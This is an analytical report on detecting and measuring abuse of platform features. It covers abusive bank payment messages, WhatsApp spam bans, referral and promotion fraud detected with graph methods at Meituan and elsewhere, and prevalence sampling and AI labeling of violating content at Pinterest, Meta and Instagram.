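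### After a case is found

The specialists can contact the victim, disconnect her phone number and email address from the payment system, or set up a new account that the abuser doesn't know about. They can send the abuser a warning letter, suspend his digital banking for three months or, in extreme cases, end his relationship with the bank. In September 2023 the bank was due to begin a pilot in New South Wales to report repeated abuse to the police, but only if the victim agreed (Commonwealth Bank, 2023).

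Warning senders may stop the abuse. The detector found 229 potentially serious cases in its first three months. The bank judged about 40 of them bad enough to send the customer a warning letter, and Cohen said those customers then stopped sending abusive messages. But the bank had no similar group of senders who got no letter, so some might have stopped anyway. It also couldn't see whether they had moved to another channel.

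Commonwealth Bank has offered the detector to other banks since 2023, and Finextra reported that it would be free. Sharing it matters because payments move between banks. The bank's word filter checks descriptions typed into its own app and website, so it presumably misses messages typed into another bank's app.

### Is the abuse growing?

By February 2026 the bank had blocked more than a million abusive messages since 2020, and its system was flagging about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year. Its earlier announcements counted different things:

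| Period | Number | What the bank counted |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, announced June 2020 | More than 8,000 | Customers who received several potentially abusive messages |
| May to July 2021 | 229 | Senders of potentially serious abuse |
| Per year, as of August 2023 | Close to 400,000 | Payments blocked by the filter |
| Per year, as of August 2023 | About 1,500 | Senders of potentially abusive messages |
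| 2020 to February 2026 | More than 1 million | Abusive messages blocked |
| Per year, as of February 2026 | About 3,600 | High-risk transactions flagged |

The figures for serious cases, 1,500 in 2023 and 3,600 in 2026, can't be compared directly, because the first counts people and the second counts transactions, and one person can send hundreds. The totals for blocked payments are also hard to reconcile. At 400,000 a year, the filter would have blocked a million payments in under three years. Blocking may have slowed, the bank may have changed what it counts, or "more than 1 million" may be a cautious round number.

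The number of blocked messages is a poor measure of harm. It includes jokes, and an abuser who tries five spellings of the same insult can add five to the total. The bank's customer advocate said the abuse was not becoming less frequent, and she linked this to rising domestic violence in Australia. She also said the bank was blocking and intervening at a higher rate. Better detection would raise this number even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

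### Judging behavior without reading messages

WhatsApp can't analyze the language of messages as the bank did, because it encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains that the company instead looks for bulk and automated messaging by examining what accounts do at three stages.

WhatsApp first screens accounts at registration. It looks at the phone number, mobile carrier and computer network, and checks whether known abusers have recently used the same network or a similar number. About 20% of its bans happened at this point, before the account had sent any messages.

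Once an account is active, WhatsApp looks at how fast it sends messages and whom it contacts. A five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certainly automated, and WhatsApp bans it immediately. A new account that writes to dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it might belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone number. In such cases WhatsApp also considers the account's history, including how suspicious its registration looked.

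The last stage uses reports and blocks from other users. Counting reports alone would let a group drive an innocent person off the service by complaining at once. WhatsApp therefore considers the relationship between the person reporting and the person reported, as the bank does. It gives more weight to a report about a first message from an unknown number. If the reported person didn't start the conversation, it checks whether the people complaining have coordinated.

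WhatsApp trains its models to predict which accounts it is likely to ban, so its ground truth comes partly from its own past decisions. This helps it catch a familiar kind of spammer sooner, but the models may also learn from mistaken bans that nobody appealed.

In 2025 WhatsApp began testing a monthly limit on messages to people who don't reply, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025). Like the bank's reply features, the limit depends on whether recipients reply, but it counts unanswered messages to everyone the sender contacts. WhatsApp also adds friction by warning senders as they approach the limit. It hasn't disclosed how many messages the limit allows.

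In 2019, WhatsApp banned about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behavior, out of 1.5 billion users. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026) puts the figure at "tens of millions of accounts per month". User growth alone can't explain a rise of at least tenfold, because that would take more users than there are people on Earth. The newer figure may cover more kinds of violation, and it counts a spammer again each time they open a new account and are banned.

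The share of bans that WhatsApp makes without user reports is also unclear. In 2019, more than 75% of banned accounts had no recent user report. In October 2026, WhatsApp banned 4,429,500 accounts in India, about 24% of them (1,052,700) before any user had reported them, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026). The lower share could mean that abusers have learned to behave more like ordinary users. It could also reflect conditions in India, or the difference between having no recent report and having none at all.

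WhatsApp hasn't published a false positive rate either. It received 15,328 ban appeals through its Indian complaints process that month, about 0.3% of the bans, but users can also request a review inside the app, and many wrongly banned people may do neither. If 1% of 20 million monthly bans were mistakes, 200,000 people would be wrongly banned each month. In August 2026 WhatsApp locked some users out for 24 hours while it reviewed their accounts. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said "sometimes we get this wrong", but the company didn't say what had triggered the reviews.

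WhatsApp built these methods to find accounts that contact many people, and they would probably miss the man with the one-cent payments. About 90% of WhatsApp messages go from one person to another, and a few hundred hand-typed messages to a former partner look much like those in an ordinary relationship. WhatsApp depends on the recipient to block or report the sender, as Instagram does with unwanted contact in its messages. The man's former partner had done that on her phone and on social media, and he turned to a payment system that had no block or report button.

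## How referral and promotion rewards are abused and detected

With a referral reward, a company gives a customer a link to share and pays the customer, a friend who opens an account with it, or both, once the friend meets some condition, such as placing a first order. Promotions give a discount or cashback to anyone whose account and purchase match the rules. People often abuse these rewards in groups, so even scoring pairs of people, as Commonwealth Bank did, may not reveal enough.

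### What the company pays for

A company that offers rewards wants new customers and extra sales, but it can observe only accounts, invitations and orders. People drain the rewards in four main ways:

- Self-referral: one person opens extra accounts and collects the reward for inviting them.
- Recruited customers: an organizer gets other people to sign up or place orders so that the organizer can collect a reward.
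- Bulk buying for resale: a group buys far more of a discounted product than one customer may, and resells it.
- Cashback kept after a refund: a customer earns a reward on a purchase, returns the goods and keeps the reward.

Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024), in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, cite a person who used 487 accounts to earn $194,800 from the delivery company DoorDash's referral program, or $400 per account. Their economic model explains why such schemes grow. Suppose a company pays $10 for each new account and a fake one costs $4 to set up. Each fake account earns a $6 profit, so the reward doesn't limit how many people will make. If the company instead divides a fixed $10,000 among all claims, each extra claim reduces everyone's share. At 2,500 claims the share is $4, and another fake account is no longer worth making. The fixed pool limits the company's losses, but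 fake claims also reduce what honest customers receive.

Halaburda and colleagues also argue that companies can be too strict about screening out people who only want the reward. If the rewarded task is useful in itself, such as supplying data or listing goods for sale, the company may benefit no matter who does it. But they treat a reward for merely signing up as a pure loss when it goes to a fake user.

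### PayPal's 4.5 million accounts

PayPal spent heavily on rewards for new customers in 2021, including a promotion that gave them $10, according to EMARKETER's *Our PayPal Core Users Forecast still stands*. The following February, PayPal (2022) told investors that it had checked these campaigns and found 4.5 million accounts it considered illegitimate.

The fake accounts made up about 1% of PayPal's 426 million accounts, and John Rainey, then the chief financial officer, called the number immaterial. But it equaled about 9% of the 49 million net new accounts PayPal added in 2021. Rainey said that excluding the fake accounts was the biggest reason the company had missed its target for new accounts that quarter.

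PayPal didn't say how it identified the accounts, how many people were behind them or how much money they took. If each account had collected $10, the total would be $45 million, but some may have received nothing. A spokesperson said PayPal had closed the accounts and tried to recover the money.

Genuine customers who joined for a reward may have cost PayPal more than the fake accounts did. Rainey said these customers used PayPal less and left more often. The chief executive, Dan Schulman, expected about 20 million customers who had made only one transaction to leave in 2022. Taking a sign-up bonus and losing interest isn't fraud, so a detector for fake accounts shouldn't flag it, but the company still gets little for its money. PayPal dropped its goal of 750 million accounts. BNN Bloomberg's *PayPal plummets after slower than expected finish to year* linked this decision to the fake accounts,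 while Rainey attributed it to the poor return on customers who rarely used the service.

Shareholders sued over PayPal's account figures, but a federal judge dismissed the case for good in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *District Of New Jersey Dismisses With Prejudice Putative Securities Class Action* (2026). The judge found that the shareholders had not given enough detail to suggest executives knew about the fake accounts when they announced the results.

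### Cashback kept after a refund

Better accounting can prevent some reward abuse without any need for detection. Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, made small purchases and returns on their own accounts with six American card issuers. Three issuers reliably took back the cashback when a refund arrived, which shows that this solution already works in practice. Two let customers keep it in some or all cases, and the sixth took it back late. Six accounts are too few to show how common the problem is.

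The rule for a simple program is that

cashback ≤ reward rate × (purchases − refunds)

The issuer links each reward to the purchase that earned it so that it can take back rewards on refunded purchases. A $200 purchase at 5% earns $10, so a $50 refund should remove $2.50. If the customer has already spent the $10, the rewards balance goes below zero, and later rewards first bring it back to zero.

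A customer who returns a sweater without thinking about the cashback leaves the same record as one who planned the return. The issuer corrects the cashback in both cases, so it doesn't have to guess anyone's intent or accuse anyone of fraud. Fake accounts and recruited customers are harder to deal with, because each claim may satisfy every rule a company can check by looking at that claim alone.

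### Chains of invited accounts

One company paid a bonus to any account that invited ten new ones, and soon noticed that several winners were sending their bonuses to the same person. In *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud*, Wu and Chen (2021) analyzed the first month of the campaign, which involved 93,237 accounts. Wu works for TigerGraph, which sells the database software they used.

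Wu and Chen represented the campaign as a graph in which each account was a point, called a node, and each invitation was a line, called an edge, joining two accounts. Accounts connected by invitations, directly or through other accounts, formed a group. The researchers then looked for groups with one of four signs: long chains of invitations, bonuses that mostly went to someone else, several accounts per phone, or members who had all invited nearly the same number of people.

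The last sign works because a program distributes invitations evenly, while real people vary a lot in how many they send. But an honest customer also has a reason to stop at exactly ten. This sign flagged 20,920 accounts, more than any other, and without it the total number of flagged accounts falls from 33,346 to 25,760.

Wu and Chen also ran two simpler checks, which looked for phones with at least three accounts and for people who received bonuses from at least three senders:

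| Method | Accounts flagged | Bonus claims by those accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple checks | 5,718 | 4,396 |
| Group statistics | 30,054 | 2,648 |
| Both together | 33,346 | 5,430 |

The group statistics found five times as many accounts as the simple checks, but the simple checks found more of the bonuses. Most accounts in a long chain were presumably there to be invited and never earned anything. A company that wants to remove fake accounts would therefore prefer the group statistics, while one that mainly wants to stop payments might start with the simple checks.

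Wu and Chen estimated that the flagged accounts took about $42,299 of the $112,798 the company paid out. They assumed 6,000 bonuses at about $7 each, but they list 5,430 in their results, which would bring the loss closer to $38,000.

The reported precision is 94.7% and the reported recall is 81.9%, with risk scores from the technology company Tencent as ground truth. The figures therefore measure agreement with another company's detector. They also imply that Tencent considered about 41% of the accounts risky, so flagging accounts at random would give a precision of about 41%.

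### Ordinary shoppers at Meituan

Recruited customers are harder to detect than chains of fake accounts, because they are real people who also shop for themselves. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines them at Meituan, a Chinese platform with more than 470 million users. Meituan's online retail business works through local dealers, who promote goods, receive deliveries at their stores and hand orders to customers. Meituan gives customers discounts and pays dealers cashback for selling certain products.

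The researchers found two main kinds of abuse. In "stocking up", an organizer recruits people to buy discounted oil, milk or beer, each staying within the limit for one account, and then resells the goods at a higher price. In "cashback abuse", a dealer gets friends, relatives or strangers to place many small orders so that the dealer earns cashback on sales that would not otherwise have happened.

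Meituan's user service team reported 315 cases involving 5,373 participants in the second half of 2024. Most of the reports came from drivers, who noticed odd deliveries, and from other dealers. The researchers classed 268 cases as stocking up and 216 as cashback abuse, so at least 169 were both. They estimated that promotion abuse costs Meituan about $10 million a year, or roughly two cents per user.

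Of the participants, 82% had also shopped normally in the past month. This is weak evidence that they were ordinary users, because any purchase outside a promotion counted as normal, including one made as cover. But some participants the researchers describe were clearly ordinary users, because they were friends or relatives of an organizer and didn't know the platform's rules.

### Why 239 statistics per user were not enough

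Meituan already had a detector that used 239 statistics about each user, such as the quantity bought and amount spent in each category over the past 7, 14 and 30 days. It combined them using XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees.

Suppose a woman buys groceries on 20 days in a month, and on three of those days she also buys two packs of discounted milk for a dealer. The six extra packs are less than the difference between what a small family and a large one buy in a month, and her spending and number of orders look normal too. She can be detected because 11 other people bought the same milk on the same three days through the same link. Statistics about her own purchases don't show this, so adding more of them wouldn't help much.

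Promotions also change quickly. Meituan ran more than 300 in six months, and over half lasted less than three days. A detector trained on abuse of last month's beer discount may miss abuse of this week's cooking oil offer.

This reasoning is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't include the older detector in their main comparison, so we don't know how much the new detector improves on it. The older detector also caught some small groups that the new one missed.

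### How a graph finds a group

PromoGuardian, the new detector, builds a graph with a node for each user. An edge joins two users if they bought the same product on the same day and their orders also had the same store, ordering location, shared link, delivery details (driver and recipient), in-app group chat, promotion, coupon type or dealer's sales incentive.

Each connection also has a weight that depends on how regularly it occurs:

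weight = days the two users appear together ÷ days the more active of them appears

In one example, five users all collect their orders from one store. The dealer has recruited three of them, Mei, Bo and Lin, who each order six days a week. On three of those days they all buy discounted milk through the dealer's link, and on two of these days they are in the same place when they order. On the other three days they buy their own groceries.

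Hua and Jun are neighbors, and nobody recruited them. Hua orders on four days and Jun on two. Both buy the milk from their own building on Monday, the first of the three milk days. Hua uses no links. Jun uses the dealer's link on Monday, after a friend forwarded it to her, and a different link on her other day.

| Pair | Same store | Same link | Same place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of Mei, Bo and Lin | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1.83 |
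| Jun and any one of them | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hua and any one of them | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Hua and Jun | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.50 |

All five bought the milk at the same store on Monday, so an unweighted graph of shared stores would link every pair and show a single group. The weights separate the recruited customers from their neighbors.

The table also shows the effect of normal shopping. Mei's own groceries lower her store connection to Bo to 0.50, but they don't affect the link connection, because she didn't buy them through a shared link.

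(The real formula also lowers weights that rest on very few orders. The researchers wanted it to rank 80 shared days out of 100 above 8 out of 10, but at their default setting both come to 0.80.)

PromoGuardian then merges the connections between each pair into one edge that carries all their weights, so the edge between Mei and Bo carries the list 0.50, 1.00 and 0.33. The full system multiplies each weight by eight learned numbers that represent the type of connection. There are eight types, so every edge carries 64 numbers.

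Next, the program calculates an attention weight for each neighbor in the graph, which sets how much that neighbor counts. It learns these weights in training, but this example assumes they equal the sums in the table. Adding up the weights on each user's edges gives 4.3 each for Mei, Bo and Lin, 2.0 for Jun and 1.0 for Hua. All users start with identical descriptions, so these differences come only from their connections, not from how much they bought.

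### Learning from few labels

Li and colleagues released a public dataset covering 5.7 million Meituan users over two weeks. They had labels for only about 9% of the users, 1.7% abusive and 7.1% normal. PromoGuardian therefore uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses each user's description and then rebuilds it. Because most users are normal, it learns to rebuild normal descriptions more accurately than unusual ones. Training also uses the labelled users to widen this gap, by raising the error for known abusers and lowering it for known normal users.

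The detector takes the 1.2% of users with the largest errors as starting points. This cutoff is based on Meituan's existing list of abusers, which contains about 1.5% of users. From each starting point, the detector follows strong edges to find the rest of the group. It scores each neighbor by multiplying the attention weight by the sum of the connection weights.

If Mei is a starting point, Bo and Lin each score 1.83 × 1.83, or about 3.4. Jun scores 0.25 and Hua 0.03. Any cut-off between 0.25 and 3.4 adds Bo and Lin and leaves out the neighbors. In the researchers' tests on the public data, this last step raised recall from 54% to 70%.

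### What the 93.15% precision means

For one week in November 2024, the team ran PromoGuardian on Meituan's live platform and compared it with five other graph-based methods:

| Method | Precision | Participants found per day | Losses avoided per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromoGuardian | 93.15% | 37,517 | $27,945 |
| GFDN | 28.59% | 17,583 | $17,534 |
| GraphSAGE | 46.00% | 15,444 | $10,044 |
| FRAUDAR | 42.07% | 13,628 | $14,515 |
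| DiG-In-GNN | 16.27% | 8,911 | $3,159 |
| COFRAUD | 17.14% | 7,527 | $5,226 |

PromoGuardian found 2.1 to 5.0 times as many participants as the other methods, but part of that advantage comes from having more data. FRAUDAR and GFDN use only data on who bought what, and DiG-In-GNN could use only three of the eight types of connection.

The connection weights also matter. When the researchers kept all eight types but set every weight to 1, precision fell to 59.87% and the number of participants found fell to 17,583. (The paper gives exactly the same number for GFDN, which may be a copying error.)

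The live test used Meituan's own risk rules as ground truth, and these are based mainly on how often people buy and how much they spend. The 93.15% is the share of flagged users who also counted as risky under those rules. The team couldn't calculate recall because nobody knew how many abusers were active that week.

The public dataset allowed a more careful test. Meituan's staff checked users in 100 randomly chosen groups, and the researchers extrapolated from them to the other unlabelled users. Recall was 69.92%. Precision was 91.07% overall, but it was 99.5% among flagged users who already had a label and only 72% among those who didn't. A platform that wants to find abusers it doesn't already know about should expect precision closer to 72%.

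The savings are also hard to reconcile with the estimated losses. Saving $27,945 a day would come to $10.2 million a year, slightly more than the entire estimated loss from promotion abuse, even though the detector missed about 30% of abusers in the public data. The loss estimate may be too low, abuse may have been unusually high that week, or some of the blocked orders may have been legitimate.

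### When innocent people are connected

Families share phones, neighbors use the same shop, and friends pass on the same discount. A graph-based detector that treats every connection as suspicious would wrongly flag many of these people, so it matters which connections it uses.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *InfDetect*, compared three kinds for insurance that pays the return shipping on purchases from Taobao. The team worked at Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, and wanted to find groups that made false claims. For each graph, they calculated what share of all connections joined two known abusers:

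| Graph | Direct connections | Connections two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Shared devices | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Payments between accounts | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Friendships | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The team chose the device graph, which makes sense when abusers run many accounts from a few phones. But the test exaggerates the difference between the device and friendship graphs, because the score also depends on how many connections innocent people have. Suppose a friendship graph has 100 connections, of which 96 join innocent people to each other and four join abusers to each other. The score is only 0.04, even though no connection joins an abuser to an innocent person. Most people have many friends on a payment app and share their phone with few of them, so friendships would score lower than devices in any case.

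Shared stores were weak evidence of abuse at Meituan. Li and colleagues measured how much of a group's total connection weight stayed inside the group. For stores, the averages were 0.90 for abusive groups and 0.85 for normal ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.32 for promotions. This is a reason to combine several types of connection, as PromoGuardian does, rather than rely on a shared address or store.

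Combining them doesn't protect every household. Suppose Hua and Jun were sisters who each ordered on six days, and on three of those days they both bought the same milk from home through a link in the family chat. Their connection would be 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.50 = 2.00, stronger than Mei and Bo's.

Setting a minimum group size offers ordinary users some protection from being flagged. Wu and Chen applied two of their four group signs, including several accounts per phone, only to groups of at least 30 accounts. But their simple check flagged any phone with three accounts, which could easily belong to a family.

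Leniency toward small groups also helps small groups of abusers. Among the groups that the researchers examined, about 85% of the abusers that PromoGuardian missed belonged to groups of fewer than ten. The largest missed group had 26 members, who split up across five stores and kept changing partners. Li and colleagues argue that such evasion raises the organizers' costs and is hard to keep up on a large scale. The reviewers noted that the paper considered such adaptation only briefly.

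Another safeguard is to check flagged users a second time before penalizing them. Li and colleagues examined the ten largest groups of wrongly flagged users and found real abuse at all ten stores involved. The innocent customers had bought the same popular products there, often at the same time as the abusers. Meituan's risk rules cleared most such customers, rating only 479 of the roughly 8,400 false positives in the public data as medium risk. At Ant Financial, a specialist examined 300 randomly chosen flagged accounts and found a precision of just over 80%, so nearly 60 of them may have been innocent.

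None of the three studies measured how often its method wrongly flagged families or people who share a phone. The specialists' labels are uncertain too. In one cluster of abusers, Chen and colleagues found an account with a clean record that the others used to exchange money. They concluded that the abusers were using it to avoid detection, but its owner may not have known what the payments were for.

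The harm done by wrongly flagging a customer depends on the penalty. In the largest case that Li and colleagues describe, three dealers organized a group of 319 people who placed 2,565 orders. Meituan lost $1,023, or about $3 per person. It banned 162 people in the group for half a year and 101 for a month, and warned the other 56. The dealers lost their promotions and cashback for six months. The one-month ban was for people with a medium rating, so the 479 innocent customers with that rating could also have been banned for a month if Meituan had applied the same penalties to them.

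## Measuring harm that detectors and rules miss

Commonwealth Bank and Meituan could check what their detectors flagged, but neither knew how much abuse the detectors missed in live use. To find out, a company has to look beyond the flagged cases. It can check a random sample of everything on its service or ask users what happened to them.

### Why counts of removals mislead

Suppose users of a social network post 10,000 harmful messages in January, and the company removes 8,000. In February users post 20,000, and the company again removes 8,000. The number of harmful messages it missed that month has risen from 2,000 to 12,000, with no change in the number of removals. Such a count can also rise just because detection has improved, as may have happened at Commonwealth Bank.

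The number of removals also doesn't reflect timing. A deleted post adds one to the total whether the company deletes it before anyone has seen it or after a million people have.

Counting user complaints isn't much better. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures harm. They point out that people don't report content they went looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the amount of violating content people saw correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

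### What prevalence measures

Meta and YouTube therefore publish a share of views:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ views of all content

In a post explaining the metric, Facebook compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Staff label a sample of the content that people saw to estimate how much of it broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The sample picks up harmful content regardless of why it got through, whether the company found it too late, took too long to review it, wrongly decided to leave it up, or never received a report about it.

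Meta (2022) wrote that prevalence gives the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?" For bullying and harassment in the third quarter of 2022, it reported a prevalence of four to five of every 10,000 views on Instagram and eight of every 10,000 on Facebook.

YouTube calls its version the Violative View Rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* puts the rate, excluding spam, at 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. The rate fell roughly eightfold over that period, with most of the drop coming by the end of 2019.

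Comparing rates over a long period like this is risky because the rules and measuring methods change too. Google warns that the rate will rise whenever it bans a new type of content, so dropping a rule should lower it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in how much nudity people saw on Instagram entirely to better measurement.

Prevalence is also a share of views, so if people watch twice as many videos and prevalence stays at 0.1%, they see twice as many violating videos. It counts every violating view equally, whether the video contains a mild insult or a death threat.

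### Rare harms need large samples

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views should contain about five violating ones. With so few expected, chance could easily make the count two or ten. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100.

| Views checked | Violating views found | 95% interval for prevalence |
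|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.02% to 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.038% to 0.066% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.046% to 0.055% |

With 10,000 views, the company couldn't tell whether a new protection had cut bullying in half. A million views would be enough, but reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. Finding no violations in a sample of 10,000 views is also weak evidence, because that result is still compatible with a rate of about 0.03%.

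Google's range for late 2024 is so narrow that, if it is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers must have checked at least 300,000 views that quarter.

### Sampling risky content more often

A company can get more out of each label by looking harder where it expects trouble, so long as it corrects for having done so. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year:

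1. It lists every image or video ("pin") that at least one person saw that day, with its number of views.
2. It takes a risk score for each pin from Pinterest's existing safety models. A pin without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new pins stay in the running.
3. It draws pins at random, but gives pins with many views or high scores a better chance.
4. An AI model labels each drawn pin as violating or not.
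5. It divides each drawn pin's views by the pin's chance of selection, so that pins with a better chance count for less.

The weight that sets a pin's chance in step 3 is

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

and the chance of selection on each draw is the pin's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The two exponents are settings. With γ at 0 the score has no effect, and with both exponents at 0 every pin has the same chance. The small constant ε keeps a pin with a score near zero from dropping out altogether.

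The estimate in step 5 is then

prevalence = sum of (views ÷ chance) for the violating pins drawn ÷ sum of (views ÷ chance) for all pins drawn

This is an inverse-probability estimator, and Pinterest's version goes back to a 1943 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose which pins the AI model reviews, so if the safety models get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

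A simplified example, which uses single views instead of pins, shows the gain and a catch. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 views in a day, of which 500 are violating, so prevalence is 0.05%. The risk model rates 10,000 views as high-risk, including 400 of the violating ones. The other 100 are among the 990,000 views it rates as low-risk. The site can label 10,000 views.

| Chance of drawing a high-risk view, compared with a low-risk one | Violating views found, on average | Of these, rated low-risk | Weight of each low-risk view | Typical error of the estimate |
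|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 20 times higher | 68 | 0.8 | 20 | 24% |
| 100 times higher | 202 | 0.5 | 100 | 29% |

Making high-risk views 20 times more likely to be sampled cuts the error by nearly half. Making them 100 times more likely raises the error again, even though the sample then contains 202 violating views. Almost all of those are views that the risk model had already rated high-risk. The estimate depends heavily on how many violating views in the sample were missed by the model, since each of those counts as much as 100 high-risk ones. The estimate is 0.04% with none, 0.06% with one and 0.08% with two.

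Feature abuse that looks ordinary is the harm a company most wants to discover, but weighted sampling measures it least precisely because a model trained on known abuse tends to give it low scores.

In three policy areas at Pinterest, weighting by risk raised the share of violating pins in the sample by 6 to 11 times, but the number of labels needed doesn't fall by the same factor. In the example, a 14-fold increase in violating views was equivalent to having only about 3.5 times as many labels. To keep readers from overestimating the gain, Pinterest's dashboards show an "effective sample size", which shrinks when a few heavily weighted pins dominate the result.

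To calculate the 95% interval, the system measures how much each sampled pin, after weighting, raises or lowers the estimate. The spread of these effects gives a standard error, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can judge the method but not how safe the site is.

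### When the labels are wrong

Pinterest could not afford this many labels from people, but its AI labeler costs about 95% less per label. Before each metric launches, the AI model must agree often enough with policy experts' labels on a set of examples, known as a gold set. After launch, human reviewers check a random selection of each day's pins, and the team repeats the gold-set test with fresh examples in case the model, the content or the policy has changed. In Pinterest's internal tests, the AI model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' score.

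A labeler that matches human reviewers may still not be good enough when violations are rare. Sensitivity and specificity describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of innocent items that the labeler labels innocent, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

The apparent rate, the share of items that the labeler calls violating, mixes correct labels with false alarms:

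apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the apparent rate is 1.2%, and the labeler has 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity. The true rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.25%. Out of 100,000 items, roughly 253 are violating. The labeler catches 202 of them and wrongly flags 997 non-violating items. Nearly five-sixths of its flags are wrong, for the same reason that most of a detector's flags are wrong when abuse is rare.

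The correction is very sensitive to specificity and much less so to sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate, if the apparent rate is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 0.29% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.22% |
| 80% | 99.1% | 0.38% |
| 80% | 98.9% | 0.13% |
| 80% | 98.5% | Below zero |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity triples the answer. To know specificity to within 0.1 points, the company would need experts to check about 38,000 innocent items, which would erase much of the savings from using an AI labeler. If the result is below zero, which is impossible, the company at least knows that its figure for specificity is wrong.

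A specificity of 99% would be far too low for harm as rare as the bullying that Meta reports. At a true rate of 0.05%, false alarms would outnumber correct labels by about 25 to 1. Using more reviewers helps. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct, says that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of innocent items and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would wrongly flag only 0.03%, which is still more than half the true rate. Reviewers also tend to misjudge the same ambiguous posts, so their mistakes aren't fully independent.

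Weighted sampling doesn't remove this problem, because a false alarm on a low-risk item gets the same heavy weight as a real violation. Pinterest can apply the correction, but it prefers to leave its main metric uncorrected and monitor the labeler's error rates. That is reasonable for spotting trends as long as the error rates hold steady, but less reasonable for measuring how much harm there is. Dobi and colleagues found that labeling decisions and shifts in topic often move the daily figure more than sampling error does, and that buying more labels doesn't fix this.

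Everything above concerns mistakes in applying a rule. A message that hurts somebody but breaks no rule is correctly labeled innocent, so it adds nothing to the harm count even when the sample and labels are perfect.

### Instagram asks its users

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, which covered 22 issues that users had raised through any channel, whether or not a rule applied. An earlier survey at the company had concentrated on experiences that broke the rules. The results of the 2021 survey became public in a court filing (Instagram, 2024).

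The researchers asked each person about five issues, chosen at random from the 22. For each, the person could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Anyone who had experienced at least one in the past week then got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it.

In the past seven days, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues. The rate was 54.1% among those aged 13 to 15, peaked at 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17, and was 31.2% among those aged 45 and over.

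The 51.6% measures dissatisfaction in general, and the answers on single issues are much more informative about harm. The 22 issues include bullying, threats of self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many ads, too many political posts, trouble posting a picture and the app crashing. Someone whose only complaint was a frozen screen is included in the 51.6%. The share who had experienced at least one of the 22 issues must have been higher, because nobody answered about more than five.

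The answers about unwanted sexual advances show why the follow-up questions are useful. Of the people who had received an advance in the past week, 68.6% said it came through direct messages, and 93.8% didn't know the sender. Designers could, for instance, limit messages from strangers to target the channel where most of the advances happened. A prevalence figure can't give designers this guidance unless the company samples private messages.

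The youngest group, aged 13 to 15, had the highest rates on eight of the 22 issues. Some of their results differed sharply by sex. The table shows these results beside figures from Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety director then working at Instagram as a consultant. He sent the figures to the company's leaders that October and later repeated them to the U.S. Senate.

| In the past seven days, ages 13 to 15 | Girls | Boys | All, in Bejar's email |
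|---|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 27.4% | 14.6% | 39.4% |
| Were the target of bullying | 8.6% | 14.4% | 21.8% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | | | 24.4%, later revised to 13% |

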